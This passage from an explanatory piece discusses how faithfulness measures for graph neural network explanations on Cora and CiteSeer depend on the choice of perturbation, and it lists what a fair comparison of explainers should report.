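Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change outside it affects the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change inside it does. Some GNNs give a different output for every different input, so anything in the neighbourhood can affect the output. Only the whole neighbourhood is then strictly sufficient, which is uninformative. An ordinary GCN is not necessarily this sensitive, but on Cora most words in a neighbourhood will change its probabilities at least slightly.

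A usable measure therefore has to ignore some changes, and researchers have to decide which. They can blank words, randomise them or delete links, and count changes in the predicted topics or in their probabilities. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, the same explanation's score can move across the entire scale depending on which edits the test makes.

Their experiment is weaker evidence than the proof, which covers node classification as well as the whole-graph tasks in the experiment. They scored three GNNs that supply their own explanations, using two ways of altering the rest of the graph. One model led by 81 to 78 under the first and trailed by 82 to 84 under the second. Scores varied by one to three points between training runs, so the reversal could be due to chance. Research from 2026 found that unfaithful explanations can pass faithfulness measures in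 models that classify whole graphs.

The measures can therefore disagree even when more than one of them is sound. A keeping test is better for someone who wants a short list of sufficient evidence, and a deletion test for someone who wants to know what would change the prediction. Neither test alone shows which explainer is best overall.

### What a comparison should report

A new comparison on Cora or CiteSeer should report at least the following:

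- The version of the dataset, the training split, and the GNN's type, number of layers and accuracy, with results from several training runs.
- What each explainer returned, and every conversion that followed, whether from edges to papers or from soft masks to hard ones.
- Scores at several sizes, along with the share of the neighbourhood that each size covers. On CiteSeer, the sizes should include one, two and three links.
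- Separate scores for keeping and deleting. For words, these should use both zeros and random values.
- The same scores for an empty explanation, a random one of equal size, and the links nearest to the target.
- Correct and wrong predictions, shown separately.
- The number of papers, and a margin of error for the difference between explainers on the same papers. Nerini and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 cases for a first look and 200 to 500 for firmer conclusions. At a score of 0.71, 100 papers give a margin of about 0.09 and 500 give 0.04.
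- A file with the score for each paper, so that other researchers can compare explainers directly or drop papers whose whole neighbourhood fits inside the explanation.
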